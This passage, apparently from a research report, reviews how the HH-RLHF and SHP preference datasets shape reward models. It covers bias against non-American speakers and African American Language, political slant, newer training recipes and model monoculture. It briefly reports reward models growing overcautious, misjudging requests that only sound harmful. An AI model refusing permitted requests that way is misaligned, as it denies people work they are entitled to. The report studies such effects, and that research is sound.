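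Most of the gap favouring American speakers opened before preference training. Preference training then brought a further significant gain for American English in Zephyr but no significant change in Starling. In these models, at least, example answers contributed more to the gap than preference labels did. HH-RLHF could still contribute to such a gap where developers train models to imitate its chosen answers.

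Models often improved in other languages even when their preference data was only in English. On a reading comprehension test in nine languages, alignment raised most scores and never significantly lowered one. On a second test, which required extracting an answer from a passage, Tülu 2 and Starling improved in most languages, but Zephyr got significantly worse in six of the nine.

Ryan and colleagues trace this difference to the models' fine-tuning examples. About 13% of Tülu 2's examples were in languages other than English, although its developers had meant to train an English model. Most of these came from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that people had shared. Zephyr's examples were 99.9% English. All four models got worse at Bengali on the second test, and only 71 of Tülu 2's more than 1.3 million examples were in that language. So a developer who trains on HH-RLHF or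 SHP may be able to offset some of the effect of the datasets' English text by adding a modest amount of data in other languages.

To compare opinions, the researchers took 245 survey questions answered by people in seven countries and measured how closely the probabilities each model gave to the possible answers matched each country's responses. Alignment moved the models towards American opinions relative to those of Jordan, China and Nigeria. Llama 2 matched Nigerians 2.5 points better than Americans before alignment, but matched Americans 3.5 points better afterwards. It matched Americans better than Jordanians by 0.3 points before alignment and by 4.5 points afterwards. Alignment did not significantly change how well the models matched Americans relative to Germans and Australians.

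These are shifts of a few points in models' answers to a questionnaire, and they may not carry over to the longer answers people ask chatbots for.

Ryan and colleagues tested the reward model behind Starling on 554 questions about countries from the subreddit AskReddit, such as which country has the best flag. For each question, the model scored 181 answers, each naming a different country. On the roughly twenty countries covered by Gallup polls of Americans, its overall ranking correlated at 0.93 with the 2017 poll and 0.85 with the 2023 poll. GPT-4 had labelled the training data, so a reward model can come to reflect American opinion without any labels from American crowdworkers.

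Yet Starling, the language model trained with this reward model, did not adopt its ranking of countries and instead ranked them much as other models based on Mistral did. The researchers' explanation is that a reward model can't change the answers to questions like these if they don't come up during preference training. This matters for every study of reward models, because a bias in the scores affects an assistant only if the training prompts raise the relevant questions.

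### African American Language in reward models

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 public reward models for bias against African American Language (AAL). AAL is a variety of English spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada, with its own grammar and pronunciation. They compared AAL with White Mainstream English, their term for what people usually call standard American English.

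The researchers started with 1,843 pairs from RewardBench, leaving out those with code, and used two existing sets of rules to rewrite the prompts and answers in African American Language. One set changes the grammar, for example by dropping "is", and the other changes spellings to reflect pronunciation. If a reward model handles both versions equally well, it should pick the better answer equally often in both.

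All 17 models were less accurate on the AAL version, by an average of 4 points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. Small changes in wording could have serious effects. For the prompt "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one reward model correctly scored a refusal above an answer that gave a number. When the researchers changed the prompt to "What my partner iPhone PIN?" and translated the refusal as well, the model scored the answer "1234" higher.

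Several of these models were trained on HH-RLHF or SHP. The table compares four of them with two whose only preference data was UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled.

| Reward model | Preference data | Accuracy, mainstream English | Change for AAL (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | Mixture with HH-RLHF, probably SHP | 83% | −2 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Mixture with HH-RLHF and SHP | 79% | −2 |
| Gemma-2B baseline | Same mixture as RM-Mistral-7B | 71% | −2 |
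| OffsetBias | Mixture with HH-RLHF | 88% | −5 |
| Tülu 2 reward model (Llama 3) | UltraFeedback | 72% | −6 |
| Tülu 2 DPO | UltraFeedback | 72% | −5 |

It is uncertain whether FsfairX was trained on SHP. Mire and colleagues leave SHP out of their list of the model's training data, but RLHFlow's published mixture of ten datasets includes it.

The models trained on crowdworkers' choices and Reddit votes did no worse than those trained on GPT-4's scores. But the table doesn't show that the older datasets are harmless, because the models also differ in size, starting point and training method. A fair test would compare a model trained with HH-RLHF and SHP to an otherwise identical one trained without them.

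Mire and colleagues think part of the drop comes from a lack of AAL in preference data. They ran a dialect classifier on the public datasets used to train the models, including the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF. The average AAL score of each model's training data was between 0.05 and 0.08, compared with 0.39 for texts written by AAL speakers. If they are right, this part of the drop would occur even if no labeller were prejudiced against the dialect.

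The researchers also compared the scores for the same answer in the two varieties. Every model scored the mainstream version higher, by between 0.44 and 1.03 standard deviations. FsfairX was in the middle, at 0.71, and RM-Mistral-7B had the largest gap.

Poor translation may explain part of this result, which looks like strong evidence of prejudice. The spelling rules turned "diversity" into "divusity", for example, and in earlier tests AAL speakers had rated texts with such spellings only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. A reward model that penalizes misspelled English would also give these answers lower scores.

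When Mire and colleagues used 2,365 human-written texts, mostly tweets, with human-written mainstream versions, six models significantly preferred the mainstream version, nine preferred AAL, and two had no significant preference. FsfairX's gap shrank to 0.05. Tweets without a prompt don't look much like an assistant's answers, which weakens this test. The drop in accuracy is therefore fairly well supported, but a general bias against AAL is less certain.

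Finally, the researchers gave the models prompts in AAL, with replies in either AAL or mainstream English. All 17 scored the mainstream replies higher, so using these models to train an assistant would push it to answer AAL speakers in mainstream English. This isn't obviously wrong. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers rated a chatbot that used AAL as less trustworthy than one that used standard English. A good assistant should understand questions in any dialect, but the speakers of a dialect should decide whether it also replies in that dialect, and they may disagree.

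### Political slant

A study of political slant relates more closely to the two datasets. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to write 13,855 pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning on the same topic. They then scored the statements with three public reward models. All three gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average, and the gap was wider in the larger models.

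HH-RLHF was very likely in the training data of all three models. One model's name includes the dataset's name. Another is UltraRM, whose training mixture included HH-RLHF and SHP. The third comes from OpenAssistant and is probably the model trained with HH-RLHF that Revel and colleagues examined. The study has no model trained without HH-RLHF for comparison, so it can't show how much the dataset added.

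This result may not reflect Reddit's Democratic lean or the views of Anthropic's workers. Fulay and colleagues also trained reward models without any preference data, using Pythia models of three sizes and four datasets of true and false statements on subjects such as school science and facts from Wikipedia. They first removed the few political examples they found. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset, the reward model still scored left-leaning statements higher. A left-leaning reward model is therefore weak evidence that left-leaning people labelled its data.

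The cause is unclear. The researchers suspected that false and right-leaning statements might share wording, such as more negatives, so they also trained simple models that count short word sequences. Wording could explain the result for only one of the four datasets.

The slant of the three public reward models depended heavily on the topic. The researchers estimated that left-leaning statements scored 1.37 points higher than right-leaning ones on climate change and 0.54 points higher on LGBTQ+ rights, while right-leaning statements scored 0.13 points higher on taxation. Harmlessness training that lowers the scores of statements that could offend a minority can't be the main explanation if the gap is far wider for climate change than for LGBTQ+ rights.

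A language model wrote the test's statements and may have phrased one side more attractively. The test's division into left and right follows American politics, so the result doesn't show how these models would treat, say, a dispute between two Indian parties.

The clearest measured effect of HH-RLHF on how models treat different groups is still the uneven refusals found in an audit of the dataset. The auditors trained the models themselves and varied only the data.

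### Different communities on one site

Reddit's voters don't form a single culture either. Stanford warns of poor transfer between cooking and car votes. The two communities may value different things in an answer, or a model trained on cooking votes may just have seen too few car answers to score them well.

*ComPO* tests the role of the community more directly. It introduces ComPRed, a dataset of preferences from Reddit that records the subreddit for each pair. The Allen Institute for AI's *Dataset Card for "compred"*, on Hugging Face, criticizes the usual training methods for assuming an average user and so disregarding finer differences between people.

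A model did worse when given the name of a random subreddit instead of the correct one, so it was using information about the community and not just benefiting from a longer prompt. The approach also avoids collecting personal details, since it only needs to know where people voted.

But a subreddit's name is a poor guide to who votes there. Users in Lagos and Los Angeles can vote in the same forum, and the larger group will usually decide the score. The method also needs someone to choose a community for each new user. A person who asks a chatbot about a sick dog hasn't said whether they want the answer a vets' forum would prefer or the one a dog owners' forum would.

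### Recording who is judging

Another response is to record who gives each judgement. Ryan and colleagues recommend that developers report their annotators' demographics, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, and point out that the makers of most later human-written preference datasets have not. No one can add this information to SHP or HH-RLHF afterwards, because Reddit's scores are totals that don't identify the voters and HH-RLHF's pairs don't identify the worker.

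The PRISM dataset, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues published in 2024, is the main example of an alternative that records who gave each rating. It has 1,500 participants from 75 countries, including samples chosen to represent the UK and US populations. Participants described themselves and what they wanted from a chatbot, then held 8,011 live conversations with 21 language models and scored the answers. Because PRISM links each score to the participant's profile, researchers can check whether a preference is widespread or comes mainly from one group.

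"The PRISM Alignment Dataset" reports that people with different backgrounds tended to bring up different subjects, and that the ranking of the models depended on whose scores were counted. HH-RLHF's workers chose the prompts as well as the labels, so a different group of workers might have produced conversations about other subjects as well as different labels.

PRISM can't simply replace the older datasets. Its 1,500 participants come from 75 countries, an average of 20 per country, and most countries have fewer than that because the British and American samples are larger. Twenty people are too few to establish what a country prefers, and people who take part in online studies in English are unlikely to be typical of countries where most people speak another language. PRISM is also small compared with HH-RLHF.

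Knowing a rater's demographic profile doesn't make their judgement more reliable. Ghafouri and colleagues found inconsistent scores in PRISM, and those scores can't be read as a cultural preference, however much demographic detail comes with them.

In other cases, culture has little to do with the choice. Liu and colleagues reproduce a PRISM conversation in which someone asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 correctly answers Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change. The participant preferred GPT-4's answer. A developer would be wrong to treat this label as a sign of what people from one country like, because the other answer was out of date.

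A developer who has profiles must also decide how much each group's preferences should count. Weighting people by population, by expected use of the model, or equally by country would each produce a different reward model. People within a group also disagree. Mire and colleagues warn against treating AAL speakers as if they all wanted the same thing, which a reward model would do if it learned one average preference per group. PRISM and the later Community Alignment dataset show these disagreements, unlike SHP and HH-RLHF, but someone still has to decide how a model should handle them.

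## Do open models still train on these datasets?

Researchers still train and test small models on HH-RLHF and SHP in 2026, but the documented preference data for released open models is mostly newer. Language models wrote most of the answers in that data and supplied many of the labels. Developers who are uneasy about whose preferences HH-RLHF and SHP contain now have plenty of other datasets to choose from.

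### A side-by-side test in 2024

In 2024, a comparison of 14 datasets by Ivison and colleagues weakened the case for both Reddit votes and HH-RLHF. They started with a 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model, which the Allen Institute for AI had built on Llama 2 using only supervised fine-tuning. They ran DPO on it separately with each dataset, using 158,530 pairs from HH-RLHF and 500,000 from SHP-2, and tested each model on 11 benchmarks covering six skills.

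| Skill | Before DPO | SHP-2 | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 55.4 | 55.4 | 54.7 | 55.3 |
| Reasoning | 47.8 | 47.7 | 46.0 | 50.9 |
| Coding | 45.1 | 40.3 | 43.6 | 45.9 |
| Truthfulness | 56.6 | 62.2 | 65.6 | 69.3 |
| Safety | 91.8 | 90.4 | 93.1 | 91.9 |
| Instruction following | 44.2 | 45.6 | 45.4 | 52.8 |
| Average | 56.8 | 56.9 | 58.1 | 61.0 |

The last column is for the better version of UltraFeedback, which averages GPT-4's separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. The version that uses GPT-4's single overall score as the label had an average of 60.3.

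The two older datasets helped mainly with truthfulness, as measured by TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that many people get wrong because of a common misconception. Both slightly lowered the model's average score on the other five skills, from 56.9 before DPO to 55.9 with SHP-2 and 56.6 with HH-RLHF. UltraFeedback raised that average to 59.4, mostly through gains in instruction following and reasoning. None of the datasets changed the factual knowledge score by as much as a point, which suggests that preference training affects how a model answers more than what it knows.

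Training on SHP-2 lowered the model's coding score by almost five points. A dataset made only from Stack Exchange votes lowered it even more, although many Stack Exchange users are programmers. Perhaps voters reward answers that explain a fix in prose, while the benchmarks test whether a program works.

Dataset size doesn't explain the ranking. When Ivison and colleagues cut HH-RLHF to 60,908 pairs, the same number as UltraFeedback, it scored 57.8 with DPO and 57.9 with PPO, against 61.0 and 62.2 for UltraFeedback. HelpSteer, whose labels come from people, scored 58.0 with 9,270 pairs, almost the same as the full HH-RLHF, which has seventeen times as many.

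The test gives only weak support for the idea that GPT-4 is a better labeller than a crowdworker, because UltraFeedback's prompts and answers are different too. AlpacaFarm allows a fairer comparison, since it released one dataset with human labels and another with GPT-4's. The human-labelled dataset scored 56.2 and the GPT-4 one 56.9, but the GPT-4 one had twice as many pairs. Ivison and colleagues put more weight on how labellers judged the answers. Datasets with a separate rating for each quality tended to do better than those with one overall verdict, whether the ratings came from people or from GPT-4.

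Some of the benchmarks may also have favoured UltraFeedback. One test of instruction following uses GPT-4 as the judge, and some of UltraFeedback's original prompts came from TruthfulQA. But neither explains the three-point gain in reasoning, where the questions have definite answers.

Mixing the older data with UltraFeedback improved a reward model's benchmark score but not the language model trained with it. Ivison and colleagues trained one 13-billion-parameter reward model on UltraFeedback alone and another on six datasets, including UltraFeedback, HH-RLHF and Stack Exchange votes. The mixture raised the reward model's score on RewardBench from 61.0 to 79.8, but the language model trained with it averaged 61.6, slightly below the 62.2 from UltraFeedback alone. With 70-billion-parameter reward models, the mixture again produced the weaker language model, at 61.8 against 62.8.

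The comparison started from Llama 2, a 2023 model. A stronger starting model might gain less from any of these datasets, or gain in different skills. The results are therefore better evidence that developers had reason to switch datasets than of how HH-RLHF would affect a model today.

### What newer recipes use

Six of the nine researchers behind the comparison also worked on Tülu 3, the Allen Institute's next family of open models, which builds on Llama 3.1. According to Djuhera and colleagues, its preference dataset, TuluDPO, contains 272,898 pairs from more than seven sources. The sources they name include UltraFeedback and WildChat, a collection of a million conversations with ChatGPT, but not HH-RLHF or SHP. Various open and commercial language models generated the answers.

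Djuhera and colleagues compared five preference datasets in 2025, including TuluDPO but not HH-RLHF or SHP. They chose datasets that appear often in research papers and on sites where developers share data, and they call such datasets building blocks for many open models, citing Tülu 3 and Hugging Face's SmolLM2 and SmolLM3. The researchers ran DPO on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B after supervised fine-tuning and averaged the results over 14 benchmarks.

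| Dataset | Size | Source of the labels | Change for Llama (points) | Change for Qwen (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | 272,898 pairs | Several datasets, including GPT-4's scores from UltraFeedback | +3.9 | +3.0 |
| ORPO | 44,218 pairs | Several datasets, with a minimum score for chosen answers | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| UltraFeedback | Over 60,000 prompts | GPT-4's scores | +1.3 | +1.8 |
| HelpSteer2 | 10,681 prompts | Ratings by more than 1,000 people | +0.4 | +0.5 |
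| Code-Preference-Pairs | Over 55,000 pairs | Bugs added to the rejected program | +0.1 | +1.6 |

This list doesn't include HH-RLHF or SHP, but that is only modest evidence that developers had dropped them. Djuhera and colleagues didn't count how many models use each dataset, and they acknowledge that other preference datasets exist. The list does show that by 2025 researchers could survey popular open preference data without including either.

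HelpSteer2 still used human raters, who scored each answer for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, so a developer can see why an answer did well. Its small gains in the table are weak evidence about human judgement, because it is by far the smallest of the five datasets. A larger successor, HelpSteer3, appeared in 2025.

Code-Preference-Pairs consists of working programs, labelled as preferred, and copies with bugs deliberately added. Nobody had to judge which version was better, so this avoids careless labelling. But the working programs contain comments that explain the code, and in many pairs the comments are the only difference. A model trained on these pairs could learn to favour commented code whether or not it runs.

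The subject matter has changed as well. Mathematics and coding make up 29% of TuluDPO, 37% of ORPO, and 40% of UltraMix, the mixture of all five datasets. HH-RLHF has few conversations about code, and none of SHP's 18 forums is about programming or mathematics. A developer training a model to do well in these subjects would need other data even if every label in HH-RLHF were perfect.

Developers also depend less on preferences of any kind in subjects where answers can be checked. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes this change at Qwen, the team that makes Alibaba's open models. A program can check a mathematical result or run a piece of code, which gives a reliable reward without a labeller. For factual questions, developers increasingly look up evidence, and they can compare the model's answer with a reference answer where one exists. They now need reward models mainly for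 matters of judgement, such as style or advice, where nobody can write down an exact rule.

### Votes return on a larger scale

The same Qwen paper also revives the idea behind SHP. Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether a reward model keeps improving with more preference data, as language models do with more text. Paid labels are too expensive for such an experiment, so the researchers used votes on public forums.

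They first compared three forums by training a separate version of Qwen 2.5 7B on 800,000 pairs from each of Reddit, the question-and-answer site Quora, and Stack Exchange. The table shows how often each model picked the right answer in five tests, where guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

| Training data | Chatbot Arena users' choices | Answers that can be checked | RMB | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
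|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 55.1% | 59.4% | 59.5% | 77.0% | 60.7% |
| Quora | 60.2% | 57.7% | 66.1% | 69.0% | 60.9% |
| Stack Exchange | 62.8% | 62.1% | 76.7% | 84.4% | 72.5% |
| ArmoRM, for comparison | 60.2% | 64.3% | 72.3% | 89.8% | 75.4% |

RMB consists mainly of GPT-4's choices, with some human checking, and RM-Bench includes answers with subtle factual errors. The reward model trained on Stack Exchange did better on every test than those trained on the other two forums. It also predicted the choices of Chatbot Arena's users better than ArmoRM, which was trained partly on HH-RLHF and SHP, although the two reward models also build on different language models.

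Reddit's poor result of 55.1% doesn't test SHP, because Wang and colleagues built their preference pairs differently. They drew two random replies to each post and preferred the one with more net votes. They did not apply SHP's rule that the preferred comment must be the later one, so many of their Reddit labels may reflect which reply came first. Stack Exchange votes have the same problem but did much better. The site's strict moderation may help, since Wang and colleagues found relatively few very short replies there.

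The topic of the forum hardly mattered. A model trained only on Stack Exchange's mathematics site correctly predicted 62.9% of Chatbot Arena choices, about as well as one trained on the whole network. Wang and colleagues conclude that preferences carry over between subjects. Some of what carries over could be a superficial preference for length, because longer replies also tend to get more votes on Stack Exchange.

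The vote margin in the training pairs didn't matter much for predicting Chatbot Arena choices either. Accuracy was 63.1% after training on pairs that differed by one or two votes, and 62.5% with pairs that differed by at least eleven. SHP's makers had recommended training on clear wins. Doing so with Stack Exchange data raised the RewardBench score from 79.9% to 85.2% but lowered the RM-Bench score from 75.2% to 71.1%.

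For the main experiment, the researchers collected as many Stack Exchange pairs as they could, about 15 million, and trained Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes on them. They followed the models' progress on three kinds of test:

| Test | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fluent answers with deliberate flaws | Improved | Improved | Improved |
| Picking the correct answer in subjects such as maths and coding | No improvement | Mixed, with worse results on some harder tests | Improved |
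| Predicting the preferences of people or GPT-4 | No improvement | No improvement | No improvement |

Where the models improved, the loss followed a power law, so each doubling of the data reduced it by roughly the same proportion. Training on more votes made the largest model better at recognising errors and correct answers, but not at predicting which answer somebody would like, even though votes record what people liked.

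Wang and colleagues looked for the cause in the length and formatting of the replies. Early in training, the model was right on 82% of the pairs in which voters preferred the longer reply, but on only 57% of those in which they preferred the shorter one. As training continued, accuracy stayed about the same on the first group and rose on the second. The model had first learned to favour length, as Singhal and colleagues found with smaller datasets, and later learned when voters preferred the shorter reply. Its choices therefore differed from those of Chatbot Arena's users and GPT-4, which depend more on style.

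When the researchers corrected for style, the largest model predicted people's preferences better than the 7-billion-parameter one, but more training data still didn't help. The researchers suspect that Stack Exchange voters and the people who labelled the tests also disagree about things other than style. That seems likely, since the voters were judging forum answers by other people, while the labellers were mostly judging chatbots.

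As training went on, the models also got worse at judging requests that only sounded harmful, though they stayed good at judging requests that really were harmful. Wang and colleagues describe this as growing caution. Small models trained on HH-RLHF had a similar problem, but HH-RLHF's red-team labels can't be the cause in this case, because the only training labels were Stack Exchange votes.

The votes were most useful as preparation for training on other data. Anthropic's researchers had tried this in 2021 with forum votes and small sets of task data, and Wang and colleagues did the same with three public datasets. When trained only on HelpSteer2's roughly 7,000 pairs, the 72-billion-parameter model picked the correct answer to mathematics problems 69.9% of the time, compared with 77.2% when it was trained on Stack Exchange votes first. Its accuracy in predicting Chatbot Arena choices rose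 less, from 64.8% to 66.7%.

Another of the three datasets was an RLHFlow mixture of about 800,000 pairs, which probably includes HH-RLHF and SHP, as the group's other mixtures do. On Chatbot Arena choices, the largest model reached 68.1% with this mixture alone, the best result of the three, and the Stack Exchange stage added less than a point. On RMB's harmlessness test, however, the mixture scored 60.5%, compared with about 69.5% for each of the other two. All three did about equally well on RewardBench's safety questions, so the weakness may be specific to one test. The datasets also differ greatly in size, which makes it hard to isolate any effect of the HH-RLHF and SHP pairs.

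Wang and colleagues then used the method in Qwen's training process. They trained two reward models on the company's private preference data, one with the Stack Exchange stage and one without, and used each to train QwQ-32B, a Qwen reasoning model. With the extra stage, scores on internal tests rose by 7.9 points for coding, 5.0 for following instructions and 4.6 for creative writing, but only 2.3 for mathematics and 1.1 for open questions. The "4% to 8%" figure in the paper's summary therefore doesn't apply to all five tests. The gain on AlpacaEval was 0.1.

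The paper's results don't support its closing claim that models can only understand human preferences once people "stop teaching them through conscious labeling". On the tests that measured preference most directly, 15 million votes stopped helping early on, and according to the paper's own discussion, progress there depends more on better annotation.

The documented recipes for released models suggest that their developers no longer use HH-RLHF or SHP. The known sources of Tülu 3's preference data are newer, and the Qwen team used private labels and added Stack Exchange votes as an experiment. The paper doesn't say that any public Qwen model went through that extra stage. We can't tell whether other developers still use the older datasets, because many publish a model's weights without its preference data. Old labels can also reach a new model through a reward model trained on them.

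### Small experiments in 2026

The older datasets are easier to find in research, often in tiny amounts. *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* (Jiang, 2026) studies how to run DPO when preference pairs have to stay on separate devices, such as phones or hospital computers. Most of the paper is proofs about how quickly training converges. To check them, Jiang simulated five users, each with 120 pairs from SHP and an 82-million-parameter model, then repeated the experiment with HH-RLHF.

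Jiang measured training loss and the size of the updates, not the quality of any answer, so the content of the labels hardly mattered. SHP was simply convenient data in the right format. The five users were supposed to have different preferences, but neither dataset records who made each choice. The paper also mistakenly credits SHP to the researchers who made UltraFeedback.

*TPMM-DPO* (Fu and Xue, 2026) uses more of HH-RLHF and a more recent model, Llama 3.2 3B. When DPO runs in several rounds, each round usually measures changes against the model from the previous round, so errors from noisy labels can build up. Fu and Xue instead measure changes against a weighted average of the models from all earlier rounds.

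The researchers fine-tuned the model on 10,000 preferred answers from HH-RLHF's helpfulness data and used 12,000 pairs for DPO. GPT-4.1 nano, acting as judge, preferred the final model's answers to those of the fine-tuned starting model 68.4% of the time on HH-RLHF prompts and 58.7% on UltraFeedback prompts. The crowdworkers' labels were used directly only at the beginning. After each round, the model generated new answers and UltraRM, which was trained partly on HH-RLHF and SHP, selected the better ones.

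*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* goes further in replacing the crowdworkers. The researchers train a small model, with as few as 125 million parameters, on 30% of HH-RLHF's labels and use it to label the remaining pairs. DPO then gives more weight to the pairs on which the small model is confident. A larger model trained this way did better than one trained on all the human labels, and the researchers report that 20% of the labels was enough.

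The trained model succeeded if another reward model scored its answer above the starting model's. As with the model-based cleaning methods, this test can't show whether the gain came from discounting mistakes or discounting unusual preferences.

Other 2026 research, such as *Human or Synthetic?*, uses the datasets to study preference data itself. HH-RLHF also remains easy to find outside the usual research sites. India's government data platform lists it, for example, although a listing doesn't show that anyone has trained a model on it.

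These papers show that HH-RLHF is still an accepted benchmark and that SHP remains in use, but not how large a share of current research uses either dataset. Results on these datasets are a fair basis for comparing two ways of handling noisy labels, but a weaker one for predicting which method would work best on a current model, because its developers would probably use different answers and labels, and no preference labels at all for mathematics and code.

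## Did reuse give open models one common standard?

Suppose three teams build open models without contacting one another. One runs DPO on HH-RLHF, another trains against a reward model that learned partly from HH-RLHF and SHP, and the third picks its reward model from a leaderboard that favours similar preferences. Although the teams worked separately, the same crowdworkers and Reddit voters influenced all three models. If those people disliked answers that admit doubt, all three models may learn to hide it. A user who checks one model's answer against another's would then learn little from their agreement.

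Researchers call this an algorithmic monoculture. Much of the work on it is about hiring, where one flawed model could cause every employer to reject the same person. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, simulated 20 employers who each interview their top quarter of applicants. If the employers ranked people at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of these rejections are appropriate, because good judges would also agree on who is unqualified. Peng and Garg argued in 2024 that monoculture may even help applicants on average, since about the same number get hired and those with offers have more choice.

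The component-sharing hypothesis, which Bommasani and colleagues studied in 2022, holds that models sharing parts, such as training data, will tend to have correlated outputs. It is the most relevant idea from this literature because preference data is only one part of a model.

A "common standard" could mean that developers use the same data or the same concepts, or that their models behave alike. Developers certainly used shared data, both directly and through reward models, although recent training recipes mostly use newer datasets. But they mixed the datasets in different proportions, and because HH-RLHF and Reddit often reward opposite things, adding more of both could make a standard less clear.

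Developers also share some vocabulary. In 2021, Anthropic's researchers defined an aligned system as helpful, honest and harmless, and other companies adopted some of these terms. But the same terms cover quite different judgements, since Anthropic's crowdworkers each had their own idea of harm and SHP doesn't label harm at all.

Whether the models behave alike is harder to settle, because they could be alike for reasons that have nothing to do with preference data.

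### How alike are the models?

Kim and colleagues tested whether models share mistakes by comparing 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they looked at the questions both got wrong. Each question has three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. The actual pairs agreed 60% of the time on average. Among 349 open models on another leaderboard, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and architectures differed.

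Random picking is a weak baseline, though. Exam writers choose wrong options that look plausible, so students who had never met would also share wrong answers more often than chance. Most of the questions also tested knowledge, which preference training hardly affected in Ivison and colleagues' comparison, so the shared errors probably come from something other than preference training.

Open-ended questions are a better test of preferences. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from every model to each of 100 requests based on those of real chatbot users, such as writing a motto or a product description. For pairs of different models, the average similarity between the answers' embeddings was between 0.71 and 0.82, where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, both advertised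 a phone case with the words "Elevate your iPhone with our". Jiang and colleagues say the causes are unclear, but suggest shared data pipelines or contamination from AI-written text.

This result also needs a better baseline. For scale, the original study gave the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, about 0.1 to 0.2. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) instead compared answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as a metaphor of time as a river and one of time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, so answers with different ideas would be expected to score near the lower end of the range for different models. The original study still showed some convergence, because its share of pairs above 0.8 was two to three times as high as among these different-idea pairs.

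The metaphors are easier to interpret than the similarity scores. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers included a river. In the original study's data from 43 open-weight models, 90.2% did. But rivers are among the oldest human metaphors for time, and neither study has human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to collect some, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

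### Fifteen thousand people and 21 models

The Community Alignment study compares models with people. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) worked with the polling company YouGov to survey 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

The researchers prepared 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing. Each prompt had an ordinary answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 and three edited answers. Two of the edited answers leaned towards opposite values, and the third was balanced. Participants saw 20 of the prompts, translated into their own language where necessary, and picked their favourite answer to each.

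The main analysis uses two dimensions from the World Values Survey, which cover 70% of the prompts. One contrasts traditional, religious values with secular, rational ones, and the other contrasts "survival" values, meaning economic and physical security, with self-expression. An answer scored 1 if it was secular or favoured self-expression, 0 if it leaned the other way, and 0.5 if it was balanced. A participant's score on each dimension was the average for the answers they chose, excluding any from Llama.

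In all five countries, the average person was close to balanced, but many people leaned clearly towards each combination of values. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts freely, 20 times each, and GPT-4o compared each answer with the balanced one. In English, almost every score was on the secular and self-expression side. The models covered only 41% of the people's scores, counting everyone who scored at least as high as the lowest model score on each dimension. This count is generous because it includes people who were more secular than any of the models.

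Part of the spread among people is probably noise. Each person answered only about 14 prompts on the two dimensions combined, so even people with identical preferences would have somewhat different averages. The models' averages are steadier because they cover all the prompts. But noise can't explain why almost all the models were on one side. The comparison is also between the answers people prefer when given a choice and the answers models write by default. Someone who prefers an answer that mentions faith might not have written one.

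The slant was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers in Hindi, so the models don't seem to have one fixed set of values across languages. The study can't link the slant to HH-RLHF or SHP, because it didn't vary what the models were trained on.

### Why similar candidates hide disagreement

Models' narrow range of answers also limits what a preference dataset can record. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user struggling with a loss. Some people would like an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If a model offers two secular answers, both groups have to choose between them, so their labels can't show whether they would have preferred a faith-based answer.

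When researchers sampled four answers to a prompt from the same model, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time, and at least one favoured survival values 30% of the time. More randomness in sampling did not reliably make these values more common, because it varies the wording more than the values expressed.

As a remedy, they propose negatively correlated sampling, in which one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. They implemented this by asking a single model to write four answers together that should "represent diverse values". This raised the two figures to 60% and 53%.

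The researchers tested the effect on training using prompts from PRISM and three sets of candidate answers: answers from Llama 3.3 alone, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and answers from Llama 3.3 with the new instruction. GPT-4o labelled whichever answer better fitted a chosen value, such as tradition, as preferred. The researchers then tried to teach that value to two Llama models with four methods, including supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Models trained on either of the first two sets expressed the value better than the original model only about half the time. Those trained on the third, more diverse set did so around 70–90% of the time.

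The experiment shows convincingly what the methods can learn from different candidate answers, because the judge stayed the same and only the candidates changed. But GPT-4o both labelled the answers and judged the results, so the experiment doesn't show what people would think of the results.

The finding matters for HH-RLHF because nearly all its replies come from successive versions of one company's models. If those models shared a value, the crowdworkers could not reject it by choosing between replies, and a more diverse group of workers would not have helped. SHP has an advantage here because people wrote its comments, but they still include only what users of 18 forums chose to write.

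Reward models have a related problem. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people judge each answer and answer pair in a set. Reward models' scores matched the human ratings less well when answers were similar in quality and people disagreed about them. A developer who uses such a model to choose between good answers may be replacing real disagreement among people with the model's own tendencies.

Zhang and colleagues built the Community Alignment dataset to record more of this disagreement. In each conversation, annotators first chose among three deliberately diverse answers and one ordinary answer from Llama, then continued with their own prompts.

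| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
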